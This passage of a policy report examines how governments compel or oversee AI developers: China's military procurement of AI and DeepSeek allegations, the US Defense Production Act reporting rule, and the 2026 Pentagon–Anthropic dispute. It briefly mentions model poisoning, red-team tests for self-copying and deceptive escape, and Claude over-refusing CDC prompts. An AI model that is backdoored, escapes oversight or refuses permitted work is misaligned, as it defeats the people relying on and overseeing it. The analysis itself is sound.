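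The notices are good evidence that companies seek this work. In 2023 and 2024, 3,789 organizations bid for AI-related contracts and 1,560 won at least one. Companies would be unlikely to compete on price for work they had to be forced to do. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, about the same as state-owned companies, which suggests that state ownership didn't decide the outcome. But each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the true success rates are lower and may differ more between the groups.

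The notices are less useful for judging how much AI the military buys. The number of AI-related awards made between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study gives it as 16. The contracts with a published price add up to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny fraction of China's military spending. Fedasiuk and colleagues had put annual spending on AI at more than $1.6 billion, although the priced contracts in their sample came to about $49 million. They reached the higher figure by applying AI's share of contracts, 1.9 percent, to the whole equipment budget of some $86 billion. This method works only if AI contracts are about as large as others and secret purchases follow the same pattern as public ones.

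Secrecy is the main weakness of both studies. About a quarter of the records collected in 2020 were confidential or secret, and the 2025 study used only public notices. An order to train a secret model would not appear in those notices, nor would a demand under the intelligence law, which involves no tender. The notices can show that the military pays many companies, but they can't rule out that it also compels some.

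### Whether companies have to share

American officials have described military-civil fusion as compulsory. Vice President Mike Pence said that law and presidential decree required companies in China to share their technologies with the military. In January 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told business leaders in Silicon Valley that Chinese companies and researchers must do so "under penalty of law". The investor Peter Thiel claimed that China's constitution required it, apparently confusing the national constitution with the Communist Party's.

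Kania and Laskai found no law that requires companies to hand over their technology. They accept that the Party can force a company to give up a particular technology if it wants it badly enough, even without a statute. But they doubt that the Party does this routinely, and they think coercion is a poor way to develop weapons, which combine parts and knowledge from thousands of suppliers. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only about 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defense work, mostly in supporting roles, up from an estimate of less than 1 percent in 2010.

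They also give examples of companies that resisted other parts of the government. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi delivered it on paper, which made it hard to analyze. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank user data for a credit-scoring program. These cases show that large companies could delay and bargain, but none of the demands came from the army or the intelligence agencies. The cases also predate the government's campaign against large technology companies, which began in late 2020. In 2022 the internet regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws. Companies might now be more hesitant to obstruct a regulator's request for data.

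Others put more weight on what the strategy has achieved. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025), a study by an American officer, credits it with speeding up the modernization of China's military. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that it was an important part of China's attempt to overtake the United States. This is compatible with her earlier argument, since a strategy can work through money. The CSET studies support Kania and Laskai on how the military gets most of its AI, but they suggest that the 2 percent estimate is a poor guide to AI suppliers, because so many of the companies that sell AI to the military are private.

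Pence and Pompeo were wrong about the law, but a weaker version of their claim is defensible. A Chinese AI company can probably decline to bid for a military contract without legal penalty, but refusing a direct demand from the security agencies would be much harder. The agencies' power comes from the intelligence law and the Party's control of the courts, and they would have it without military-civil fusion.

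### The allegations about DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model performed nearly as well as the best American models. In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. According to the official, DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in purchasing records of the military and its suppliers and had provided services to military research institutions. The official also accused it of sharing user data with China's surveillance system. Reuters could not verify the purchasing records, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. Earlier that year, China's foreign ministry said that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally.

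There are many purchasing records, but they are limited evidence that DeepSeek helped the military. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone can download and run them without contacting the company, and a military unit that asks for DeepSeek in a tender may get it from a reseller. Infobae's *El régimen chino acelera la integración de DeepSeek en tareas militares* (2026), which draws on research by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes one such supplier, Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company cleared for classified projects. Shanxi 100 Trust won one of the main military contracts linked to DeepSeek and builds its systems mostly on Huawei processors. Its sales show only that the military wants DeepSeek's models. The claim about services to research institutions would be much more serious if true, but the official gave no public evidence for it.

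The official alleged that the company cooperated "willingly," and none of the allegations included an order under the intelligence law or any other statute.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek develop models that the Chinese military later used. He based the letter on documents from Nvidia. Nvidia responded that it made no sense for China's military to depend on American technology. That response didn't establish whether the military was using DeepSeek.

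According to the letter, training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The forbidden training run, on 10,000 H100s for twelve days, would take 2.88 million hours and cost about $5.8 million at DeepSeek's own estimate of $2 an hour. In the notices that McFaul and colleagues studied, one of CETC's institutes won a $5.1 million contract to build a system for combining and using large amounts of data. The Chinese military could therefore pay for the forbidden run out of an ordinary procurement budget. If a developer wanted the money, the government would need only a classified contract, so nobody at the company would have an order to challenge.

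### What 2026 added

The US government has responded inconsistently to the allegations. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that the White House had held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies, to avoid raising tensions with China. Because the reported reason was diplomatic, the decision does not show that the allegations are false. In October the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with other companies' products built on them. China objected, according to *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (Associated Press, 2026).

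The November report by the two House committees gives more specific evidence, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes. In a notice of July 10, the military sought DeepSeek to support "intelligent penetration" at a cyber range, a closed network where staff practice attacks. In January 2026 it had sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models for a command system, and in October 2024 it had requested Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. The committees did not identify a real operation that used DeepSeek. The requests fit a wider pattern described in *China's Military AI Wish List*, in which Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 and found the military seeking AI for uses ranging from combining sensor data to supporting commanders' decisions.

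The evidence about Zhipu is more direct. The committees reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They concluded from this, with "moderate confidence", that the unit has a line of contact to Zhipu, but did not report what was said at the meetings. The visitors could have been buying software, asking for technical help or making demands. The Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for supporting China's military modernization, and Zhipu said at the time the decision had no factual basis.

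Compulsion matters less for existing models whose weights are public. The Chinese military can download the weights that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have published, and the companies can't prevent it from using those models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If developers stopped publishing their best weights as a result, the military would need their cooperation to get them and would have more reason to demand it.

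## 2023 to 2025: using the Defense Production Act to require reports on AI training

A Party committee or a state-appointed director can tell the Chinese government what an AI company is planning, but the US government usually has nobody in that position. On October 30, 2023, President Biden tried to get such information through the Defense Production Act (DPA). In Executive Order 14110, he told the commerce secretary to require AI developers to report on their training runs, security and safety tests. The Commerce Department relied on section 705 of the act, which lets the government demand information, rather than Title I, which lets it direct production.

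### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from two groups. The first was companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The second was anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster, including cloud companies that only rented out their chips.

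Section 3 of the order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and can be used in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model can meet the definition even if it refuses dangerous requests.

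Developers had to report on three subjects:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. This interim duty didn't require companies to run such tests, so a developer that ran none had less to report.

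Cluster owners had to report the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster. In Section 4.2, Biden also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on the companies' chips. For the cloud rules, he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the national emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. He used the DPA only to require developers and cluster owners to report on themselves.

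### The thresholds

The order set numerical thresholds for computing because a company can estimate before training how much computing a model will take, but can't be sure whether the model will be dangerous. These thresholds applied until Commerce defined its own. The department proposed some changes in September 2024.

| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
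| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Network linking the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second, in one data center | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |

Sparsity is a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and chipmakers often quote the higher speeds it allows. The threshold for biological data, such as DNA sequences, was much lower because of the worry that a fairly small model could help someone design a pathogen.

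The time a training run takes is

t = W / (S × u),

where W is the number of operations, S is the cluster's peak speed, and u is the share of that peak it achieves in practice. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical peak (u = 1), would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds to reach the model threshold, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs lose time while chips wait for data from memory or from one another. At 40 percent use, the same run would take 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days. The cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes.

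About 100,000 H100s, which would have cost some $3 billion in 2025, could perform 10^20 operations per second at peak, assuming the speeds used earlier for the forbidden training run. The order did not specify the precision of the numbers in each operation. An H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so on a strict reading 50,000 would be enough to reach 10^20.

The forbidden run would have been below both reporting thresholds. Its 5 × 10^24 operations are a twentieth of the 10^26 that triggered a report, and its 10,000 H100s have about a tenth of the computing speed that did. A run of that size would have been reportable only if the model was trained mainly on biological data. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires reports starting at about 10^22 operations. The American threshold was about ten thousand times higher, too high to check whether companies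 were complying with that agreement.

### The rule that Commerce proposed

On September 11, 2024, the department proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), that would have put reporting under the order on a quarterly schedule. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, companies would have emailed a notice listing any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they had under way or planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

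The schedule could have let a company finish a short training run before reporting it. A company that decided on April 16 to start a 29-day run, for example, could have finished in mid-May and not reported it until July 15, and Commerce might not have had detailed answers until mid-August. The rule covered the foreign branches of American companies, but apparently not their subsidiaries incorporated abroad.

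The proposal was broader than the order in one respect. It said the order required a fourth category of reports, on "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security, but section 4.2 of the order contains no such category. The addition would have let officials ask a developer about almost anything it was doing with a large model.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company even if there were 15. By comparison, a mandatory survey of chipmakers in 2022 took an average of 16 hours, according to Holland & Knight's *Got Mail* (2022).

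### What the government collected before January 2025

Without waiting for the rule, Commerce sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan the same day at Stanford. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) lists ownership of the training data among the items companies would have to report, but the order requires them to report who owns the model weights.

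The department later wrote that the survey had collected information on the subjects in section 4.2, which implies that at least some companies answered. It has kept the answers confidential, so outsiders don't know which companies replied or what they disclosed. When the rule was proposed, "all or virtually all models in use" had still been trained with less computation than the 10^26 threshold, so many of the answers probably dealt with plans, security measures and tests of smaller models.

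The public had until October 11, 2024 to comment on the rule. Even if Commerce had finished it that autumn, the first practical deadline for notices would probably have been January 15, 2025. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AGORA's database of AI policies still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and Commerce does not appear to have adopted it afterward. The regular quarterly reports thus seem never to have begun.

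Trump revoked Biden's instruction but left section 705 intact. As long as the act is in force, a president can send out a similar survey without asking Congress. Trump has so far preferred voluntary oversight. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, expands such oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing or approval before release.

### Whether section 705 covers these reports

Section 705 expressly covers studies of how well American industry can support national defense. Lawyers and politicians disagreed about whether it also covers ongoing reports on a technology that companies build mainly for civilian customers.

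Commerce justified the reporting requirement by the needs of the defense industry. It said that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software already used AI and that more capable models could improve their products, so the government needed to know which companies could supply such models. The government also needed test results, because an unreliable model could cause accidents in a weapon. It needed security details because an enemy could steal or manipulate the model. Commerce also wanted to know what dangerous abilities developers had found, so that it could judge whether the defense industry needed investment to counter them.

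The last step is the hardest to fit into a study of industrial capacity, because whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a pathogen has little to do with whether American companies can supply the army. The government can reasonably answer that the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security. A broader difficulty is that the Bureau of Industry and Security promoted the reports as vital for making AI meet "stringent standards for safety and reliability". A critic could cite this as evidence that the agency wanted to regulate the technology, and section 705 gives it no general authority to do that.

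At a U.S. House hearing, the chair called the order's use of the act "executive overreach" and illegal. She argued that the country was not at war and that AI is not a temporary emergency, so the new powers had no natural end. She cited a letter in which the attorneys general of 20 states told the commerce secretary that the reporting requirement lacked a legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, argued that presidents had historically used the act for tangible shortages and production crises, and that the act's definition of national defense is too narrow to cover the AI order.

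These objections are stronger against Title I than against section 705. Section 705 lets the government collect information without a war or an emergency, and the bureau has long used it in peacetime. The concern about time limits is more serious, because a survey normally ends when the companies have answered. But the statute lets the president require "reports and the keeping of such records" without limiting how often, which fits quarterly filing reasonably well.

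Raimondo's best-known defense came in June 2024, when Representative Jay Obernolte questioned her about using a wartime law and she pointed to other uses of the act, such as those involving semiconductors. *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigned against the order, treats this as an evasion. Her example was stronger than the group allows, because the 2022 chip survey was compulsory and covered a largely commercial industry. But the survey was a single questionnaire about supply chains and foreign sourcing, so it set no precedent for demanding safety tests of future products every quarter.

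In its comment on the rule, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation also warned that the reports could slow innovation and endanger trade secrets. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged Congress to consider narrowing the act, because stretching it could undermine its use in a real crisis. These are policy arguments, so a court could accept all of them and still find that the act allows the government to require the reports.

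The defenders included Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. His paper with coauthors, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024), ranked legal powers by how useful they were likely to be for overseeing AI. It rated the DPA "particularly promising", along with export controls and the emergency powers law that Biden used for foreign cloud customers, and placed the Atomic Energy Act and the government's review of foreign investment lower. The ranking shows that the order's legal basis had support among specialists, but it covers the act as a whole and doesn't mean that every question in a survey would survive a lawsuit.

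Other supporters wanted the government to ask for more. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI. The paper recommended fuller quarterly reports on safety practices, a registry of chips, and a confidential channel for employees to report to the government.

Commerce probably had the better case for requiring reports on clusters, planned training and security, which resemble its traditional questions about capacity. Its case for requiring safety test results was weaker but defensible. The fourth category, "other information", was the most open to legal challenge, because officials could have used it to ask questions unrelated to the defense industry. A judge could have upheld some questions and rejected others.

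No company appears to have sued over the reporting requirement, so no judge had the chance to rule on it. Rozenshtein notes that Biden's use of the DPA still makes it harder for a developer to claim that the act doesn't apply to AI at all. This advantage for the government is limited, because a court that accepts AI as part of the industrial base would still have to decide whether a particular demand is lawful, and a demand to accept unwanted work is far more burdensome than a questionnaire.

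Congress has so far focused elsewhere. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031. The bill would also allow the priority powers to be used only after a declared national, natural-disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. That condition applies to Title I, so it would not prevent another AI survey in peacetime.

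### A survey of 3D printing

The government still uses the information power. On November 16, 2026, the Defense Department and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of roughly 500 companies in additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. They based it on section 705, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). The departments want to know why getting printed parts approved for military use takes so long and costs so much. They plan to use the answers to set common standards and decide where to invest.

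Most of the act's powers had been due to expire on September 30, almost seven weeks earlier. Officials evidently thought section 705 was still in force, presumably because Congress had extended it. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that Congress had passed a stopgap law that funds the government until December 11, and that law may have included an extension.

The Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that receive its section 705 surveys that they are required to respond. Companies therefore have less choice than the trade column *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide* suggests. The columnist wondered whether companies would comply with the survey, which asks about spending, machine use, metal powder supplies and software, and expected some to answer "with trepidation".

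The 2026 survey is much closer to the traditional use of section 705 than the AI reports were, because it covers parts for ships, aircraft and munitions, which the military is likely to buy. The administration that revoked the AI order still relies on section 705, but the survey does little to settle whether that power extends to the safety tests of a commercial model.

### Who gains from the reports

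Under the 2023 order and the proposed rule, a developer did not need permission to start a training run, and Commerce could not use a report to stop one, even if officials disliked the model. The developer had to answer officials' questions, including who held the model's weights, but it did not have to hand over the weights.

The reports would still have made stronger measures easier. Officials would have known where the largest clusters were, who held the weights and what each company planned to train in the next six months. If they later wanted to send a rated order, this information would have helped them choose a company and told them when its cluster would be busy. Commerce wrote that the government must be ready to ensure that American models are "available to the defense industrial base".

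Section 705 keeps companies' answers confidential, so the reports would also have been withheld from foreign governments unless the president determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defense. A president could use that exception to show American companies' reports to Chinese inspectors under an AI agreement, but China could not demand it. An agreement that relied on these reports would therefore need its own rules for sharing them, and probably a change to the statute.

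The reports also depended on companies telling the truth. Chaudhry's confidential channel would have let employees tell the government about a training run that their company had hidden. It would have been no help if the government had ordered the run itself, because the government would have received the employees' messages.

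## 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2024 the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to request information from AI developers. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make one of them, Anthropic, supply its Claude models on the military's terms. He would have needed Title I of the act to do so, rather than the information power Commerce had used. The government instead banned Anthropic's products, and two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about the ban.

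### From contract talks to a federal ban

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which is based mostly on facts that neither side disputed. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

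Anthropic's usage policy, the contract rules on what customers may do with Claude, was looser for the military than for the public. For example, it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services. Rozenshtein gives the deadline as 180 days.

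Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged contract drafts by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. The emails stayed polite, but the two sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

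Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. Or he might invoke the DPA to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" meet the department's demand.

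At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies like the Defense Department to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Several agencies stopped using Claude the same day.

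The paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on March 2, Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Who should decide what the military does with a model

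The government's main argument is that Congress and the president, whom voters can remove, should decide what the armed forces may do, rather than an unelected software supplier. If every supplier could add its own limits, commanders might have to consult a contract before acting. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over its lawful military uses.

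As an example, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said to him on December 4 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. That requirement would be hard to justify in combat. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

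Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the ban on autonomous killing on technical grounds, saying Anthropic's tests had convinced it that Claude was not reliable enough. On surveillance, he relied more on a gap in the law. He argued that existing statutes were not written with AI in mind, so a promise to stay within them would protect Americans less than it seemed to. He also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

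That offer weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto, because a customer who can replace a supplier doesn't need its permission for long. The department's concern was more reasonable in the short term, since it gave itself about six months to remove Claude. The democratic argument explains why a company should not decide what soldiers may lawfully do, but not why any particular company must help them do it.

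Rozenshtein would rather have Congress set the rules for military AI, and thinks Anthropic would then have been far more comfortable selling to the military. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in one of the two cases, though his February analysis of the Defense Production Act contains arguments that support both sides.

### Claude without the contractual limits

The government does not appear to have issued a DPA order to Anthropic. Lin's account, which runs to August 2026, includes only the threat of one, and no court has decided what the act would have allowed. Hegseth could have meant that Anthropic must supply the same model without the contractual limits, or that it must retrain the model to remove limits built in by training.

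On the first demand, the government would argue that it wanted the same product on different terms, and Lin's findings support this. The usage policy for military work was purely a matter of contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Its engineers would have had nothing to change. The department already had working copies of Claude. It lacked only permission to use them in two ways and a supply of future models on the same terms.

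The government could have used the priority power to send Anthropic a rated order. Anthropic could have refused it on the ground that the buyer wouldn't meet its regular terms of sale, since both prohibitions had always been in its military policy. Officials could have replied that Anthropic had just agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, so its terms were open to negotiation. The Commerce Department could also have removed this ground for refusal.

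Officials could also have invoked the allocation power by calling the removal of usage limits one of the "conditions" that the president may set. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the clause favors the government. But the power covers who gets a material or service and how much of it. The Pentagon already had Claude, so an order that only rewrote the contract would not have allocated anything. A court could accept that objection, though it would be weaker if the order also covered new models.

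Anthropic's best reply on the facts would have been that its restrictions are part of the service and that it had never sold Claude without them, so the government was asking for a new product. This argument is hard to make because both versions consist of the same files and give the same answers. Similarly, a car rental company that drops its rule against racing is still renting out the same car. Rozenshtein notes that Bullock thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

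The major questions doctrine would have helped Anthropic somewhat. Under this rule, courts expect clear wording from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Anthropic could have argued that Congress never clearly let officials rewrite a supplier's terms on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government would have answered that the DPA explicitly authorizes it to direct private companies, and that this dispute concerned only one supplier.

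On balance, the government probably had a slightly better case, mainly because the demand required so little of Anthropic's staff. A free speech claim would not have changed this much, because Anthropic would still have been free to criticize the order and a contract clause restricts the customer's conduct rather than the company's speech.

### A retrained model

Retraining would have required Anthropic's staff to make something, and, as Baker pointed out, the act does not clearly require a company to accept orders for products it doesn't ordinarily make. Anthropic's evidence to the court about how it changes its models would have helped its case. Its engineers can't patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so they have to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Anthropic could also have cited the rule on items that a company does not supply.

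The government could have answered that Anthropic often adapts its models for customers. It had made Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The government would rely on the word "capable" in the act, and these examples show that Anthropic was capable of retraining a model. But Anthropic did this work voluntarily, and it did not remove the two prohibitions in either case.

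The major questions doctrine is much more useful to a company facing this demand. The act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. If that covered any development work a company had the skill to do, the president could order a software firm to write any program he considered necessary for national defense, or a drug company to research any compound. A judge would probably want the act to state that power more clearly.

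Anthropic could also have argued that the order compelled it to speak. If a developer makes editorial choices when it trains a model, an order to remove the model's refusals forces it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court recognized that using algorithms to select content is sometimes protected expression. Several justices questioned how far that principle goes, and Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled for AI. The claim would be weaker for a model that only the military uses, because its users would know who ordered the change and would be unlikely to mistake the model's answers for Anthropic's opinions.

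An order for the forbidden training run would also require a new model. But if that model differed from the developer's other models mainly in size, the developer could not easily claim that the government was forcing it to express anything, so it would have to rely on the wording of the act.

### When the act expires, and a bill to change it

Congress seems to have extended the DPA beyond September 30, 2026, as the November survey of 3D printing suggests. The extension was most likely in the stopgap law that funds the government until December 11, and in that case it would probably end the same day. If Congress did not extend Title I, a rated order issued since October 1 would have no legal force unless Congress revived the power retroactively.

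The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the renewal bill that a House committee approved in April, would change several parts of Title I. Its sponsors introduced it on February 25, the day after Hegseth's threat, but its text does not mention Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August.

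| Part of Title I | Now | Under H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for using the powers | "Necessary or appropriate" for national defense | "Necessary" |
| Control of the civilian market | Findings that the material is scarce and essential | The same findings, plus a declared national, natural-disaster or public health emergency |
| Time limit on that control | None | One year, with one extension of up to 180 days |
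| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Regulations on rated orders | Commerce can override a company's optional grounds for refusal | Agencies may also waive rules to speed up purchases of critical technologies |

The bill adds the emergency requirement to section 101(b), which restricts only the general control of a material in the civilian market, though the Congressional Research Service describes the requirement as a limit on all of Title I. If courts read section 101(b) as Baker does, an official could still send a rated order to a single AI company without an emergency. Even where the requirement applied, a president could often meet it. In 2023, for instance, Biden could still rely on the emergency Obama declared over cyberattacks in 2015.

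Deleting "or appropriate" might matter more to a company like Anthropic. In the February meeting, Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers, which would make it harder to call an order to Anthropic necessary. But the president would still be the one who "deems" the order necessary, so judges might not look closely at his reasons. The power to waive regulations helps the government. If AI models count as critical technologies, officials could use it to set aside the rule that lets a company refuse to supply something it doesn't sell.

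### The California ruling

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and a different court heard the challenge to each designation. The older statute, section 3252 of title 10, dates from 2010 and lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. Lin suspended the designation under that statute on March 26, along with the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

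Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a deployed model, and within weeks the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing in July.

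Lin answered that the department tests every new version before using it, and that the government had produced no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances, so the worry had some basis. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

The government was left with its lack of trust in Anthropic. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the department had skipped required steps:

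- Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the files showed that anyone had considered one.
- The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, not from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.
- Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the designation. It saw the reasons only after it had sued.

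Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its public statements, so its free speech claim did not depend on whether training a model is speech. To win, it had to show that the statements were protected, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial motive for the punishment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the post announcing his decision. Michael had written in his memo that the risk rose as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and Lin found that it had not proved this.

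She also counted the DPA threat against the government. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had considered an order that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Any official who threatens both to compel a company and to exclude it takes a similar risk, because each threat undermines the reasons for the other.

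Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, an argument based on the steel seizure case. She also left the department free to choose other suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors was the easiest measure for her to reject, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it.

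### The Washington ruling

The second designation rested on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court was less sympathetic, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" and did not want judges to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

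On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that a law firm summarized in the National Law Review. The result depended largely on how the two statutes differ.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
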